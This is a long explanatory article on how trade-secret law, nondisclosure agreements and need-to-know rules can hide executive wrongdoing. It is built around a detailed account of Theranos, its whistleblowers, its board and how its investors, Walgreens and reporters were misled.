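# Corporate secrecy used to hide executive wrongdoing, from Theranos to AI companies

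## How trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements and need-to-know rules work

Companies keep information from competitors, and often from most of their own staff, because an idea that anyone can copy is worth less to the firm that paid for it. A company's secrecy regime consists of contracts, limits on access, monitoring and penalties for leaking. It usually protects what the company says it protects, such as a recipe or the design of an unreleased product. But executives have also used the same contracts and limits on access to keep employees, boards, investors and regulators from learning about wrongdoing.

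The blood-testing company Theranos is the best-known example. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised more than $700 million for a machine that would supposedly run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. *The Big Lesson Silicon Valley Can Learn From the Theranos Scandal* (Marinova, 2018) recounts that when a Fortune reporter asked about the technology in 2014, the company told him his questions were "getting into the realm of trade secret". Tyler Shultz, an employee who reported the company's failures to outsiders, later said, "Fraud is not a trade secret." That is hard to dispute morally, but it is less obvious legally because of how the law defines a trade secret.

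### What makes information a trade secret

Under US federal law, nearly any kind of business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets the two conditions in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The information must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Some texts list secrecy separately from value and so count three conditions, though the substance is much the same. These include the guide to trade secrets from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*.

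A patent office examines an invention before granting a patent, but a trade secret needs no registration, and a judge decides whether information qualifies only if a dispute reaches court. So when an executive tells a reporter or an engineer that something is a trade secret, the claim is usually untested, and the listener usually cannot test it without seeing the information.

Information about failures can also meet the value condition. WIPO gives the example of unsuccessful attempts to control a medicine's adverse reactions, because a rival who learned of them could save the time and money of trying the same thing. Hannah Dawson, writing as a law student in Loyola University Chicago's *Whistleblowers and Trade Secrets*, goes further and argues that the failure of Theranos's technology was itself a trade secret. The company guarded it, and keeping it secret was valuable because investors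 and partners such as the pharmacy chain Walgreens would have walked away had they known.

Dawson is right that neither condition mentions honesty, though a court might well answer that the law protects an advantage over competitors, while Theranos had an advantage over its own investors. On her reading, someone like Shultz gets protection from a separate exception for people who report suspected crimes through approved channels.

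### Why the law encourages more secrecy

Companies that do too little to protect their secrets can lose trade-secret claims in court. Superb Motors, a car dealership, sued a former shareholder for allegedly taking its customer list, which it had built through $1.5 million of advertising. In March 2025 a federal court in New York accepted that the list probably had economic value but refused to treat it as a trade secret. The dealership had firewalls, usernames and passwords, but it showed the court no signed confidentiality agreements, according to *Passwords Aren't Enough*, a note on the case by the law firm McGuireWoods. Six months later, in a similar dispute between car dealers, Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the trade-secret claims (*Memorandum and Order*, 2025), partly because the company had described its secrets too vaguely, and partly because it had identified no nondisclosure agreements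 and had not said that it restricted the information to employees who needed it.

*Using Contracts As Evidence Of Trade Secret Protection* (Frederick, Gabranski and Walther, 2024) reviews a year of rulings and finds the same pattern in several states. In a Tennessee case, the company used two-factor authentication and tracked who opened its database, but the judge still thought it was unlikely to win, mainly because its outside contractors had signed nothing.

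WIPO's *Eight steps to secure trade secrets* (2016) reports that confidentiality agreements mattered most when courts found a company's secrecy measures reasonable, and that judges often praise companies that let no single employee see a whole process. It also advises staff to mark a document confidential if they are unsure whether to do so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived manual for prosecutors, warns that information might not qualify as a trade secret if any low-level employee of a very large company could access it. The law firm Bradley's *Tips for ensuring that your clients trade secret security measures are reasonable* (2017) recommends visitor logs and escorts, and says that a "vibrant culture of secrecy" helps a great deal.

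Reasonable measures need not be the strictest possible ones, and too much secrecy gets in the way of work. In a hypothetical example from WIPO's guide, a company keeps its client database on one computer in a locked room, and staff wait two days for permission to use it. The sales staff give up on the database or find a way around the rules. These rules hurt the company's own efficiency, but nothing in the trade-secret test counts against an owner for hiding too much or hiding it from the wrong people. Lawyers would give the same advice to a company with a real invention and a company whose invention doesn't work, so the strictness of the rules tells an outsider very little about whether the invention is real.

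### The tools, one by one

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids someone from revealing specified information. It lets a company show a design to a supplier or new engineer without losing control of it. WIPO advises companies to say clearly which information an agreement covers and to exclude anything already public.

Many nondisclosure agreements also cover information that is not a trade secret. In a fairly harmless example from WIPO, a manufacturer still uses an outdated production process. The process is widely known, so it cannot be a trade secret, but the company binds its employees to keep quiet because it would be embarrassed if its main competitor found out. The Weinstein Company, Harvey Weinstein's film production firm, bound employees to secrecy about "any confidential, private, and/or non-public information" they obtained during their employment, according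 to the Federation of American Scientists. That wording covers misconduct as well as film scripts. Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, call such contracts blanket NDAs and note that they can stop employees from disclosing anything negative about a firm, including sexual harassment.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise a company, even with facts that are public. These agreements are routine in layoffs, as Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) explains, and a departing employee can reasonably ask the company to accept the same restriction. After a dispute, both sides may prefer to part quietly. But truth is often no defence for someone who breaks the agreement. National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* describes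 a Georgia case in which former employees signed a settlement with such a clause, then accurately told others that their old employer was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes. The state's Court of Appeals still upheld the judgment against them.

Need-to-know rules, or compartmentalization, give each employee only the information their own task requires. WIPO's guide gives the examples of a consulting firm that opens a client's folder to the five people on the project but not to its other 500 staff, and a factory that divides a production line so that no worker understands the whole process. Employees cannot leak information they never had or take it to a rival, but the same restriction can keep them from recognising a failure when they see only part of it.

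Legal privilege keeps communications between a client and a lawyer confidential when the client is seeking legal advice, and courts will not normally order either of them to hand those communications over. Without it, people would hide the worst facts from their own lawyers and get bad advice. A company can abuse privilege by sending awkward discussions through its legal department, or by having lawyers run an internal investigation to keep the findings from regulators. In the United States, privilege does not shield the underlying facts from discovery. A judge can also set it aside if the client used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud, but someone first has to know enough to ask the judge to do so.

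Companies can also use pay to enforce secrecy. Startups give staff much of their compensation in shares or share-like units, which employees earn over several years. The portion an employee has already earned is called vested equity. Companies use equity to keep people from leaving, and a rule that takes it away from an employee who sells secrets to a rival gives an NDA some force. If the company can also cancel vested equity when a former employee criticises it, or refuse to let that person sell, this is a bigger threat than a lawsuit to someone whose savings are mostly in the company's shares. The company can carry out the threat without going to court, where a judge might find the contract unenforceable.

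### Five employees and one process

Compartmentalization is the hardest of these tools to judge, because it can hide a failure even when every employee is honest and competent.

Suppose a company sells a machine that analyses samples in five steps and promises customers a correct result at least 80 percent of the time. Five employees each run one step and see only that step's records. Each step meets its target of going right 95 percent of the time, so all five employees are satisfied with their work. But a result is correct only if all five steps go right. If errors at different steps are unrelated, the machine's accuracy is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, which is less than the company promised.

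Each employee can work out only that the machine is right at most 95 percent of the time. It could be far less accurate, and that employee's records wouldn't show it. If four of the employees broke the rules and shared their records, they would get 81 percent and be reassured. Only the executive who receives all five sets of records can see that the machine misses its target. That executive doesn't need to threaten anyone, because no employee has anything to report.

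If each step instead went right 99 percent of the time, the machine would be right about 95 percent of the time and the company would be honest. The access rules would be the same, and the five employees' working days would be nearly the same. The important difference is whether someone who does not answer to the executive, such as an outside auditor or an inspector who reports to the board, also sees all five sets of records.

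In real companies, information spreads between departments more than this, because employees talk and notice when a machine keeps breaking. Shultz described the missing technology as "an open secret within Theranos", according to Michigan Public (2022). When information spreads this way, the contracts matter more, because they determine what employees who have worked out the secret can risk saying.

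### Secrecy about a technology, its results and its executives

A company can usually show whether a machine works without revealing how it works. It can let an outsider run the machine on samples with known answers and count the errors without opening the case. Drug regulation goes further. Manufacturers submit their formulas and test data confidentially to the US Food and Drug Administration, and the public learns whether the drug was approved without learning how to make it. IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy* (2019) uses this arrangement to argue that secrecy and oversight can coexist, and blames Theranos more on greed and credulous investors than on trade-secret law.

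The same article offers Apple as proof that a very secretive company can be honest. The comparison is limited because secrecy about results is most dangerous where customers cannot judge the product themselves. Anyone who buys a phone finds out within a day whether it works, so Apple's secrecy about performance has to end at the launch, but a patient who receives a wrong blood test result may never find out.

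The line between method and results is not always clear, because a record of what went wrong can be worth money to a rival, as in WIPO's example of the failed drug research. That is an ordinary business reason to keep test failures from a competitor, but it doesn't justify keeping them from the board or from a regulator who is entitled to them. An NDA with the regulator's outside experts would deal with any worry about leaks. Secrecy about how executives behave is easier to judge. A rival cannot build a better product by knowing that a chief executive harassed an assistant or lied to the directors, so the usual commercial argument for secrecy hardly applies.

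### Levels of certainty and the choice of cases

Corporate wrongdoing is proved when a court has found it or the person responsible has admitted it, charged when a prosecutor or regulator has formally brought a case, and alleged when anyone else asserts it. A true allegation can take years to prove, and many allegations are never proved because they are false. The Theranos case went through all three stages. *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (KFF Health News, 2016) reports that Shultz emailed his complaints to Holmes in April 2014. At that point they were allegations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Holmes with fraud in March 2018. In January 2022, nearly eight years after Shultz's email, a jury in a criminal trial convicted Holmes on four counts. The jury had heard testimony that Theranos isolated employees from one another in the name of trade secrets, according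 to *United States takeaways from Holmes unsuccessful trade secret defense* (Global Compliance News, 2022).

Courts have also found executive fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but no court has found fraud in the three disputes at AI companies, most of which involve OpenAI.

Those disputes are useful to compare with Theranos, FTX, the ride-hailing company Uber and the shopping app Nate because court filings, official investigations or detailed reporting document them all unusually well, and because they differ in who lacked the facts. At Theranos, the board, regulators and most of the staff lacked them, and at Uber, mainly regulators and the public did. FTX's customers did not know where their money was. Nate's case concerns what investors believed about its software, and the AI disputes concern what directors, former employees and the public were able to learn.

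Because all of these cases came to light, they can show how secrecy hid wrongdoing and what eventually exposed it, but not how often this happens. A company whose secrecy successfully hid fraud would not be among them, nor would the thousands of companies whose NDAs protect only ordinary information such as price lists. Court records are also selective. *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement*, a 2025 law journal article, points out that judges mostly see NDAs when one side alleges a breach and both are willing to argue about it in open court, which is unlikely to be typical.

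## How Theranos kept its staff from knowing that the technology did not work

Theranos began selling blood tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, and told customers that it needed only a few drops of blood from a fingertip. A Wall Street Journal piece that month said its devices could automate more than 1,000 tests. Holmes had reviewed and approved the piece, according to the *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed when she appealed her conviction.

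Theranos offered patients a little over 200 tests. According to the SEC's (2018) complaint against Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and at the time Holmes's boyfriend, it ran at most 12 of them, or less than 6 percent, on the Edison, a small analyser of its own. It ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers that its engineers had altered to accept fingertip samples. For the remaining hundred or more, it used the same kinds of machine as other laboratories or sent the samples to an outside laboratory.

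Those figures come from a charge, but the trial record supports the most important one. Judge Nguyen (2025) wrote in *USA v. Holmes*, the appeals court opinion that upheld both executives' fraud convictions, that Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only twelve of them on the Edison. A newer device, the miniLab, never tested a patient's sample, as Holmes admitted on the witness stand.

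Many of Theranos's hundreds of employees did not know that the technology did not work. Others had figured it out, by Shultz's account, and Holmes and Balwani needed them to keep quiet.

### The company's own list of secrecy measures

On 2 May 2012 David Doyle, who worked at Theranos, emailed Holmes a draft trade-secret policy that she had asked him to prepare for team leaders. The email later became exhibit 15055 in the criminal case.

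In *Trade secret policy reminder*, Doyle (2012) asked for identity checks, key cards that opened only certain doors, locked storage cabinets and a ban on unauthorised recordings. Databases needed passwords and automatic time-outs. Visitors had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before entering, and a second one on behalf of any organisation they represented. Suppliers had to sign one before the first confidential conversation, and their contracts were to forbid reverse engineering. Employees and consultants signed a general agreement, and further ones for particularly sensitive tasks. Anyone who stopped working with the company was to be reminded of their obligations and asked to return or destroy confidential material.

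An honest company would use nearly all of these measures, and WIPO and the law firms quoted in the previous section recommend most of them. A startup with a working blood analyser and much bigger competitors would have good reason to lock its cabinets.

Two passages in the draft look worse in hindsight. Doyle reminded team leaders that "negative information" about what does not work can also be a trade secret. That is legally correct, but a reader could easily have concluded that the Edison's failures were a company secret. Doyle also asked staff to notify management promptly of any security lapse or "suspected misconduct". In context he seems to have meant leaks and theft. But the draft does not mention directors, regulators or outside lawyers, so it gave employees who suspected management itself no one else to report to.

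### Rules inside the building

The company went further than Doyle's list. Security guards escorted visitors everywhere, even to the bathroom, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, a law-firm blog. Managers discouraged employees from talking to each other about their work and advised them not to name the company on LinkedIn. The company also monitored people's activities and access, and kept many of its own staff away from its laboratories and devices, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. Its account draws on a book by John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos in 2015.

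Theranos also kept its proprietary equipment in a separate room from the commercial analysers. This let the company show visiting laboratory inspectors one room without the other, as Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos* (2019) recounts.

The code names are harder to explain as ordinary security than the escorts and key cards. The SEC alleged that Balwani told laboratory employees to use code names in the company's information systems for the commercial analysers, so that even colleagues at Theranos would not know that patients' samples were tested on other companies' machines.

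Holmes testified that she had hidden those machines from investors because advisers had told her that Theranos's alterations to them were trade secrets. This is plausible for the 50 to 60 tests run on altered machines. Standard analysers need more blood than a fingertip gives, so Theranos diluted the samples, according to Carreyrou's account in Relihan's *4 red flags that signaled Theranos' downfall*. A rival might have paid to learn how to do that well. But that reason doesn't apply to the hundred or more tests that Theranos ran on ordinary machines or sent elsewhere, because they involved no alterations to protect. Theranos could also have kept the details of its alterations secret while admitting that it had bought the machines.

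Employees who left were still bound by the agreements they had signed, and they knew that the company sued people. Holmes sued three former employees, alleging that they had taken trade secrets. Carreyrou told an audience at MIT that people who raised questions at Theranos left or were fired or sidelined, and that many others never went to regulators, the press or the board because of the lawsuits and the "airtight" agreements. His sources probably included more unhappy former employees than contented ones, but sworn testimony at the trial supports much of what they told him.

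### Who could see the failures

Scientists in research and development were the first to know that the Edison was not ready. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who had worked on several versions of the device, testified that all of them had consistent problems. By the launch date, Theranos had not validated any test on any version, meaning that nobody had formally shown that the tests were accurate enough for patients. Several scientists resigned rather than see unvalidated tests used on patients. Holmes responded to their concerns by saying that she had made a promise to the customer, Walgreens, and had little choice but to go ahead.

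However, prototypes often fail in a development laboratory, and a scientist who left in September 2013 was not there to see what the company did next. Clinical laboratory staff, who tested patients' samples, could see the technology failing every day in their quality-control results.

Before a machine tests patients' samples, a technician runs a quality control check on it, using material for which the laboratory already knows the correct result. If the machine's result falls outside a set range, the machine has failed, and under Theranos's own protocol the technician could not then run patients' samples on it. Federal rules let each laboratory choose the range, within accepted guidelines. In proficiency testing, an independent body sends samples to many laboratories and compares their results. Both checks produce a pass or fail that a technician can read without understanding the chemistry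 inside the machine.

A salesperson or software developer would normally see neither. An engineer who altered commercial analysers in the summer of 2013 knew that the company used them, but could have believed they were a stopgap and that the Edison ran most of the tests. Only Holmes and Balwani saw everything. The SEC described them as the company's only senior managing executives, and Holmes admitted that "ultimately all roads" led to her. In texts to each other, they called the laboratory a "disaster zone".

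Unlike the five employees in the previous section's example, a new technician at Theranos could notice the problem within weeks, because the Edison failed so often. Need-to-know rules could limit how many people saw the failures, but could not hide them from the technicians who used the device.

Erika Cheung, one of those technicians, testified that employees would delete up to two of the six data points in a test to get the result they wanted, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. Suppose a machine tests one sample six times and returns 12, 19, 20, 20, 21 and 28, and the right answer is 20. The average is correct, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings scatter, is about 5, or a quarter of the true value. If someone deletes the lowest and highest readings, the average stays at 20, but the standard deviation drops to about 0.8, or 4 percent. The machine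 then looks precise to anyone who sees only the four remaining readings, even though it will still give some patients results as far off as 12 or 28.

### Adam Rosendorff

Rosendorff became director of the clinical laboratory in 2013, after leaving a children's hospital in Pittsburgh for Theranos, which he thought would be the next Apple. In principle, he was the person best placed to stop bad results from reaching patients, because a laboratory director answers to state and federal regulators for the quality of the tests.

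A few days before the Walgreens launch, Rosendorff emailed Holmes and a vice president, Daniel Young, to ask for a delay of a few weeks. He also went to Holmes's office, where she had taped to the window the number of days left, and told her that the potassium, sodium and glucose tests were unreliable. He testified that she trembled, that her voice broke, and that she told him the laboratory could fall back on conventional machines where needed (O'Brien, 2021, *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*). The launch went ahead on schedule, though Rosendorff agreed under cross-examination that it was at first open only to friends and family.

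Theranos also kept Rosendorff on a need-to-know basis. He testified that colleagues left him off emails about worrying test results but copied in Holmes and Balwani. When he did find a problem, he could not always get the company to act. He told it to stop using its own device to test for hCG, the hormone that indicates pregnancy, but it continued. One patient's hCG result suggested that she was miscarrying when her pregnancy was fine.

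He eventually asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's licence and began forwarding emails to his private account because he did not trust Theranos to keep them for a government investigation. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement but judged that breaking it was the smaller risk. He resigned in November 2014. Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories, reports that he considered filing a whistleblower lawsuit on the government's behalf. In the end he talked to a lawyer and then, off the record, to Carreyrou, who later called him "my first and most important source".

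Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, took over as laboratory director. He visited twice and spent roughly ten hours on the job over the following year. He worked too little to learn much about the laboratory, so Theranos did not need contracts or locked doors to keep information from him.

Holmes's lawyers found a weakness in Rosendorff's testimony. He told prosecutors that doctors complained about Theranos results much more often than about those of his previous laboratory, in Pittsburgh. But Redwood City Pulse reports that in an earlier civil case he had testified that complaints were no more common than at some other busy laboratories. This undermines his comparison with Pittsburgh, but not the emails in which he recorded his worries before the launch, when there was no trial to influence what he wrote.

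### Erika Cheung

Cheung joined as a laboratory associate in October 2013, straight from university. She had two other job offers but chose Theranos because she admired Holmes and the company's mission, she said in *The Whistleblower*, a podcast episode published by Metacast.

Theranos needed a lot of blood to check its tests and sometimes paid its own employees to donate. This let Cheung compare results from two kinds of machine on her own blood, which was unusual in a company that kept information separated internally. The Edison indicated a vitamin D deficiency every time, but conventional machines did not. In November, a month after she started, the Edison also failed its vitamin D quality control, and she alerted colleagues, according to Fox Business in *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

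Senior managers told Erika Cheung that nothing was wrong. Tech Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower's path to coming forward?* adds that someone told her to delete data points, and that her tally sheets of failed tests kept disappearing. She compared notes with Tyler Shultz and quit in April 2014, after about seven months.

At the trial, the defence tried to use her junior position against her. Holmes's lawyer, Lance Wade, got her to testify that she had seen only a small part of the company's operations and that managers were trying to fix the errors with better protocols, Courthouse News reports. He also had her acknowledge that technicians ran quality control on special materials rather than patients' blood, and that federal rules limited her to simple tasks supervised by people with doctorates, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies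 in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*.

Some of this is fair, since a technician at one bench cannot say how a whole company performs, and new laboratories do have early problems. But controls always use material with a known answer, because nobody knows in advance what a patient's blood should show. The argument that Cheung saw only a small part also applies to almost everyone at Theranos, since the company arranged its work that way. A need-to-know rule can keep an employee from seeing the whole problem and then give the employer a reason to dismiss what the employee did see. Federal inspectors later examined the laboratory, and Holmes conceded at trial that their report vindicated the quality-control concerns Cheung and Shultz had raised.

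After Carreyrou contacted her, Cheung agreed to an interview despite her nondisclosure agreement. Theranos identified his sources before he published, and its lawyers threatened her. She told TheJournal.ie (2019) that she also believed the company had hired private investigators to follow her. She filed a complaint with the federal health regulators only after that, on a lawyer's advice.

### Tyler Shultz

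Shultz was the grandson of George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. He met Holmes at his grandfather's house while he was a student, and went to work for her full-time in September 2013. Carreyrou told Shultz's story in a 2016 Wall Street Journal article, which appears in the American Inns of Court's *Blowing the Whistle on Fake It Til You Make It* (2021). Much of the article is Shultz's own account.

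He started on the team that checked the accuracy of the Edison's tests before the laboratory used them on patients. When he reran tests on the same blood, the results varied widely, and he says the company routinely omitted outlying values from its reports. One report listed the sensitivity of a test for a sexually transmitted infection as 95 percent, meaning that it would detect 95 of every 100 infected people. The two sets of experiments behind the report showed 65 and 80 percent. The test might therefore miss 20 or even 35 of every 100 infected patients, while a reader of the report would expect it to miss five.

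Shultz took this to Holmes in early 2014, and she sent him to Young. Young said that some results had fallen into an "equivocal zone" and that other methods had later resolved them. That could account for the gap, but it would mean that the 95 percent figure described the Edison combined with those other methods, and that a patient tested on the Edison alone would not get that accuracy.

By then Shultz had moved to another team and could see the daily quality-control checks, which the Edison often failed. He says Balwani pressed laboratory staff to run patients' samples anyway. In March 2014, while still an employee, Shultz wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory under the name Colin Ramirez. He described how Theranos handled the state's proficiency testing (PT), and an official replied that it sounded like "a form of PT cheating". Shultz's message was the first known complaint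 to a regulator about the company's laboratory.

In April Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied several days later, belittling Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science and writing that he would already have held anyone else in the company accountable for such an email. Shultz quit the same day. As he was leaving the building, his mother phoned in a panic, because Holmes had called George Shultz to warn that his grandson would "lose" if he pursued a vendetta. That evening he and a colleague tried to persuade his grandfather over dinner, but failed.

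Carreyrou reached Shultz through LinkedIn the following March. Shultz called back on a prepaid phone, which he thought would be harder to trace, and the two met in a beer garden in May 2015. That same month, according to messages that prosecutors showed the jury, Balwani named Tyler, Erika and Adam to Holmes as the likely sources, and she replied, "I know." The need-to-know rules probably made the sources easier to identify, because they limited how many people could have told a reporter about the quality-control failures.

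A few weeks later George Shultz invited his grandson over to talk without lawyers, and asked if he would sign a one-page confidentiality agreement. After agreeing, his grandson learned that two lawyers were waiting upstairs. They came from Boies, Schiller & Flexner, the litigator David Boies's firm, which had taken half its fees in Theranos shares. Boies has said that the shares did not affect his judgement.

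One of the lawyers, Michael Brille, handed Shultz a temporary restraining order, a notice to appear in court and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets. Brille pressed him to admit that he had talked to the Journal, but Shultz refused. The next day Brille returned with a document in which Shultz would swear that he had never spoken to any third party about Theranos and name every current or former employee he suspected of having done so. Signing it would have meant making a false statement under oath and helping the company find its other critics.

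Brille says he remembers these events very differently. He says George Shultz had invited the lawyers, who wanted to learn which trade secrets Tyler had disclosed. An assistant to George Shultz said he did not agree with Brille's recollection.

Tyler Shultz never signed. He says that private investigators followed him and that his parents discussed selling their house to pay for his defence. They begged him to accept whatever the company wanted. Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* describes a later talk in which he recalled sleeping with a knife beside his bed. By late 2016 he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and he and his grandfather were communicating mostly through lawyers. The threats stopped after the Journal published its first article in October 2015. Holmes admitted at trial that she had been aggressive towards the three sources, and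 claimed to regret it.

### Legal rights that nobody could count on

All three had some law in their favor. Rogal (2021), in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal*, a law review article about a Theranos whistleblower's experience, identifies anti-retaliation statutes, trade-secret statutes and ordinary contract law as possible sources of protection. Rogal concludes that these protections were "neither readily accessible nor certain", and that this helped Theranos, whose strategy depended on extracting nondisclosure agreements and enforcing them aggressively.

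An employee had reason to hesitate. A judge may refuse to enforce an agreement that conceals a danger to patients, but an employee normally finds that out only after breaking the agreement and paying a lawyer to argue the point. The outcome also depends heavily on whom the employee tells. Shultz's complaint to New York State was easier to defend legally than his conversation in the beer garden, though the conversation did far more to expose the company. Rosendorff's forwarded emails raised the further question of whether he could keep copies of confidential documents to protect himself. Shultz's family spent the $400,000 even though no trial ever settled whether he had broken his agreement.

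Kate Kenny, who studies whistleblowing at the University of Galway, reaches a similar view of Cheung's case in *Lawfare Tactics and Legal Advice at Theranos* (Kenny, 2024). She argues that legal rights give whistleblowers little help against an employer with a famous law firm, and that even a good lawyer is often not enough.

The law has since become somewhat clearer. In 2016, the year after Carreyrou's first article, Congress added an exception to trade-secret law for people who share confidential information with the authorities. IPWatchdog describes this federal protection as strong, but it does not cover talking to a reporter.

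## How Theranos misled its board, partners and regulators, and how it was found out

Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff saw the Edison fail, but people outside the laboratory had to ask whether it worked. An investment firm sent Theranos two pages of written questions, Walgreens counted how many of its customers had blood drawn with a needle in the arm, and a Fortune reporter kept asking about an answer that made no sense to him. Theranos responded with demonstrations and documents, and sometimes said the information was a trade secret. The directors seem to have asked the fewest questions, although they had the strongest right to an answer.

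### The board

Theranos's directors included two former US secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, the former senator Sam Nunn, the retired general James Mattis and the retired admiral Gary Roughead. IPWatchdog points out that Kissinger, Shultz, Nunn and Mattis had no background in medicine. They lacked the expertise to judge a validation report, but they could vouch for Holmes's character, as Kissinger did in Fortune's June 2014 cover story. *Elizabeth Holmes's Fortune cover star moment* (Sen, 2026) quotes him as saying, "She's like a monk."

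Roughead and Shultz later gave depositions in a lawsuit by Partner Fund Management (PFM), an investment firm that had backed Theranos. Both had believed that the Edison could run all of the company's tests, according to MedCity News' *Theranos board*. Shultz testified that he "didn't probe into" whether it worked as advertised, even after newspapers reported that it didn't. "Since I didn't know, I didn't have anything to look into," he said. Roughead said he lacked the information to tell whether the reports were true.

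But as directors, either man could have asked to see the quality-control records. Shultz's answer is also hard to reconcile with the April 2014 dinner at which his grandson tried to tell him what was wrong.

PFM alleged that Theranos had misled its directors about how it ran its tests and had hidden its purchases of commercial machines. A company spokesperson replied that none of the three directors who gave depositions had said he was misled. This proves little, because a director who didn't ask which machines the laboratory used would not have been given a false answer about them.

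A director who did ask would have had little power to act on the answer. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018) against Holmes and Theranos, she persuaded the board and shareholders in early 2014 to create a class of shares that carried 100 votes each and went only to her. Shareholders had only a few days to consider the plan. Afterwards she held just over half the shares and more than 99 percent of the votes. Even if later fundraising had cut her stake to 2 percent, she would still have had two-thirds of the votes. Shareholders elect directors, so Holmes could replace anyone on the board who opposed her.

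### What investors saw

Investors usually met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder of documents. At the demonstration, someone pricked the visitor's finger, and staff either put the blood into a Theranos device or took it away. Nguyen recounts employees' testimony that the device on show was running a "null protocol", which tested nothing, while colleagues secretly tested some visitors' samples on commercial machines.

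When some investors tried the service at a Walgreens store, the SEC alleged, Holmes told employees to remove from the order any test that Theranos could not run on blood from a fingertip. PFM's managing partner still had blood drawn from his arm with a needle. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Holmes and Balwani falsely assured him that this blood had also gone to a Theranos device.

In January 2014 PFM sent Holmes and Balwani its two pages of questions, hoping to leave "no ambiguity" about what the technology could do. Theranos replied that the technology had no limitations. Holmes also told PFM that Theranos made its own analysers and had earned more than $200 million from work for the military and drug companies. In fact it had earned about $290,000 from the military and $9.6 million from drug companies. If Theranos had cited secrecy and refused to answer, PFM would have known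 there was something it could not see, but the false answers gave it no such warning.

The binder looked like independent evidence, though much of it came from Holmes. It included press articles by journalists who had interviewed her, so investors who took them as confirmation were reading claims she had made herself. It also included reports on the technology with drug companies' logos. Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logos to reports Theranos wrote, and had made the conclusions more favourable, shortly before emailing them to Walgreens in April 2010. She told Walgreens they were independent reports by Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough.

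Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable". *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)*, a transcript in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, records Holmes testifying in her defence that nobody at Pfizer had sent her its internal review. But prosecutors cited testimony that Pfizer had told her it saw no use for the device, and in any case she knew that Pfizer had not put its logo on the report. She was still sending the reports to investors in 2014. One investor, Daniel Mosley, described the "Pfizer" report as the most extensive evidence he had that the technology was reliable.

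### What Walgreens saw

Walgreens signed its first contract in July 2010, after Holmes told its executives that Theranos could run hundreds of tests on blood from a fingertip in less than an hour. Her lawyers later pointed out that Johns Hopkins, the university and hospital system, had evaluated Theranos's device. But according to the Department of Justice, Johns Hopkins never validated the machine itself and relied on information from Theranos.

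The SEC alleged that in the summer of 2013, just before the launch, Holmes had staff set up Edisons and miniLabs in a room where Walgreens executives gave blood. Theranos then ran some of their tests on altered commercial machines without telling them. She also had staff fill a room in the clinical laboratory with miniLabs, which were not ready for patients, and led the executives through it. At the end of that year, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early. The SEC alleged that Walgreens would not have agreed if it had known that other companies' machines ran most of the tests.

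Walgreens could count how many patients in its own stores had blood drawn from a vein. Throughout 2014 Theranos promised that the figure would be under 10 percent, but it never fell below 40 percent. Theranos could not stage this measurement, though it did not show whether the test results were accurate. By August Walgreens had cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200, while Holmes kept giving investors projections that assumed 900. Investors might have discovered the difference by calling Walgreens, if its executives had felt free to answer.

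### Fortune and the Wall Street Journal

The Fortune reporter, Roger Parloff, had also noticed the needles. In *How Theranos Misled Me* (Parloff, 2015), he describes asking Holmes in May 2014 why some customers still had blood taken from a vein. She said the company was "scaling" and that vein draws helped it handle the volume. He couldn't see how, so he asked again, and she talked about how Theranos configured its systems and about their growing capacity. When he returned to the question later, he got the reply about trade secrets.

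In place of an answer, Theranos showed Parloff what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, and he accepted them although he lacked the expertise to assess them. He also assumed that the company had adapted all 214 tests on its online menu to its own devices. He wrote in his article that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe.

Theranos could have admitted, without revealing anything about its chemistry, that it could not yet run most of its tests on blood from a fingertip.

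Parloff wrote in 2015 that he did not think Holmes had lied to him, though he believed she had misled him intentionally. But prosecutors wrote that she had falsely told him that Theranos did "not buy any analyzers from third parties", a claim that appeared in the article and that she later sent to investors. Theranos denied misleading him, replying in *Letter to the Editor* (Buchanan and Task, 2015) that it had been "honest and transparent".

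Unlike Parloff, Carreyrou had sources who had worked in the laboratory. In his first article, published in the Wall Street Journal on 15 October 2015, a former senior employee said that Theranos was running only about 15 tests on its own technology in December 2014. A company spokesperson denied the allegations but refused to give specifics, citing trade secrets.

A week later Theranos published a figure after all. It said that in December 2014 it ran more than 80 tests from a fingertip, all but "a few" of them with "proprietary technologies". It may have been counting tests run on commercial machines it had altered, but those 50 to 60 tests and the 12 on the Edison add up to 72 at most. The company's willingness to publish a number suggests that the number had never been a trade secret.

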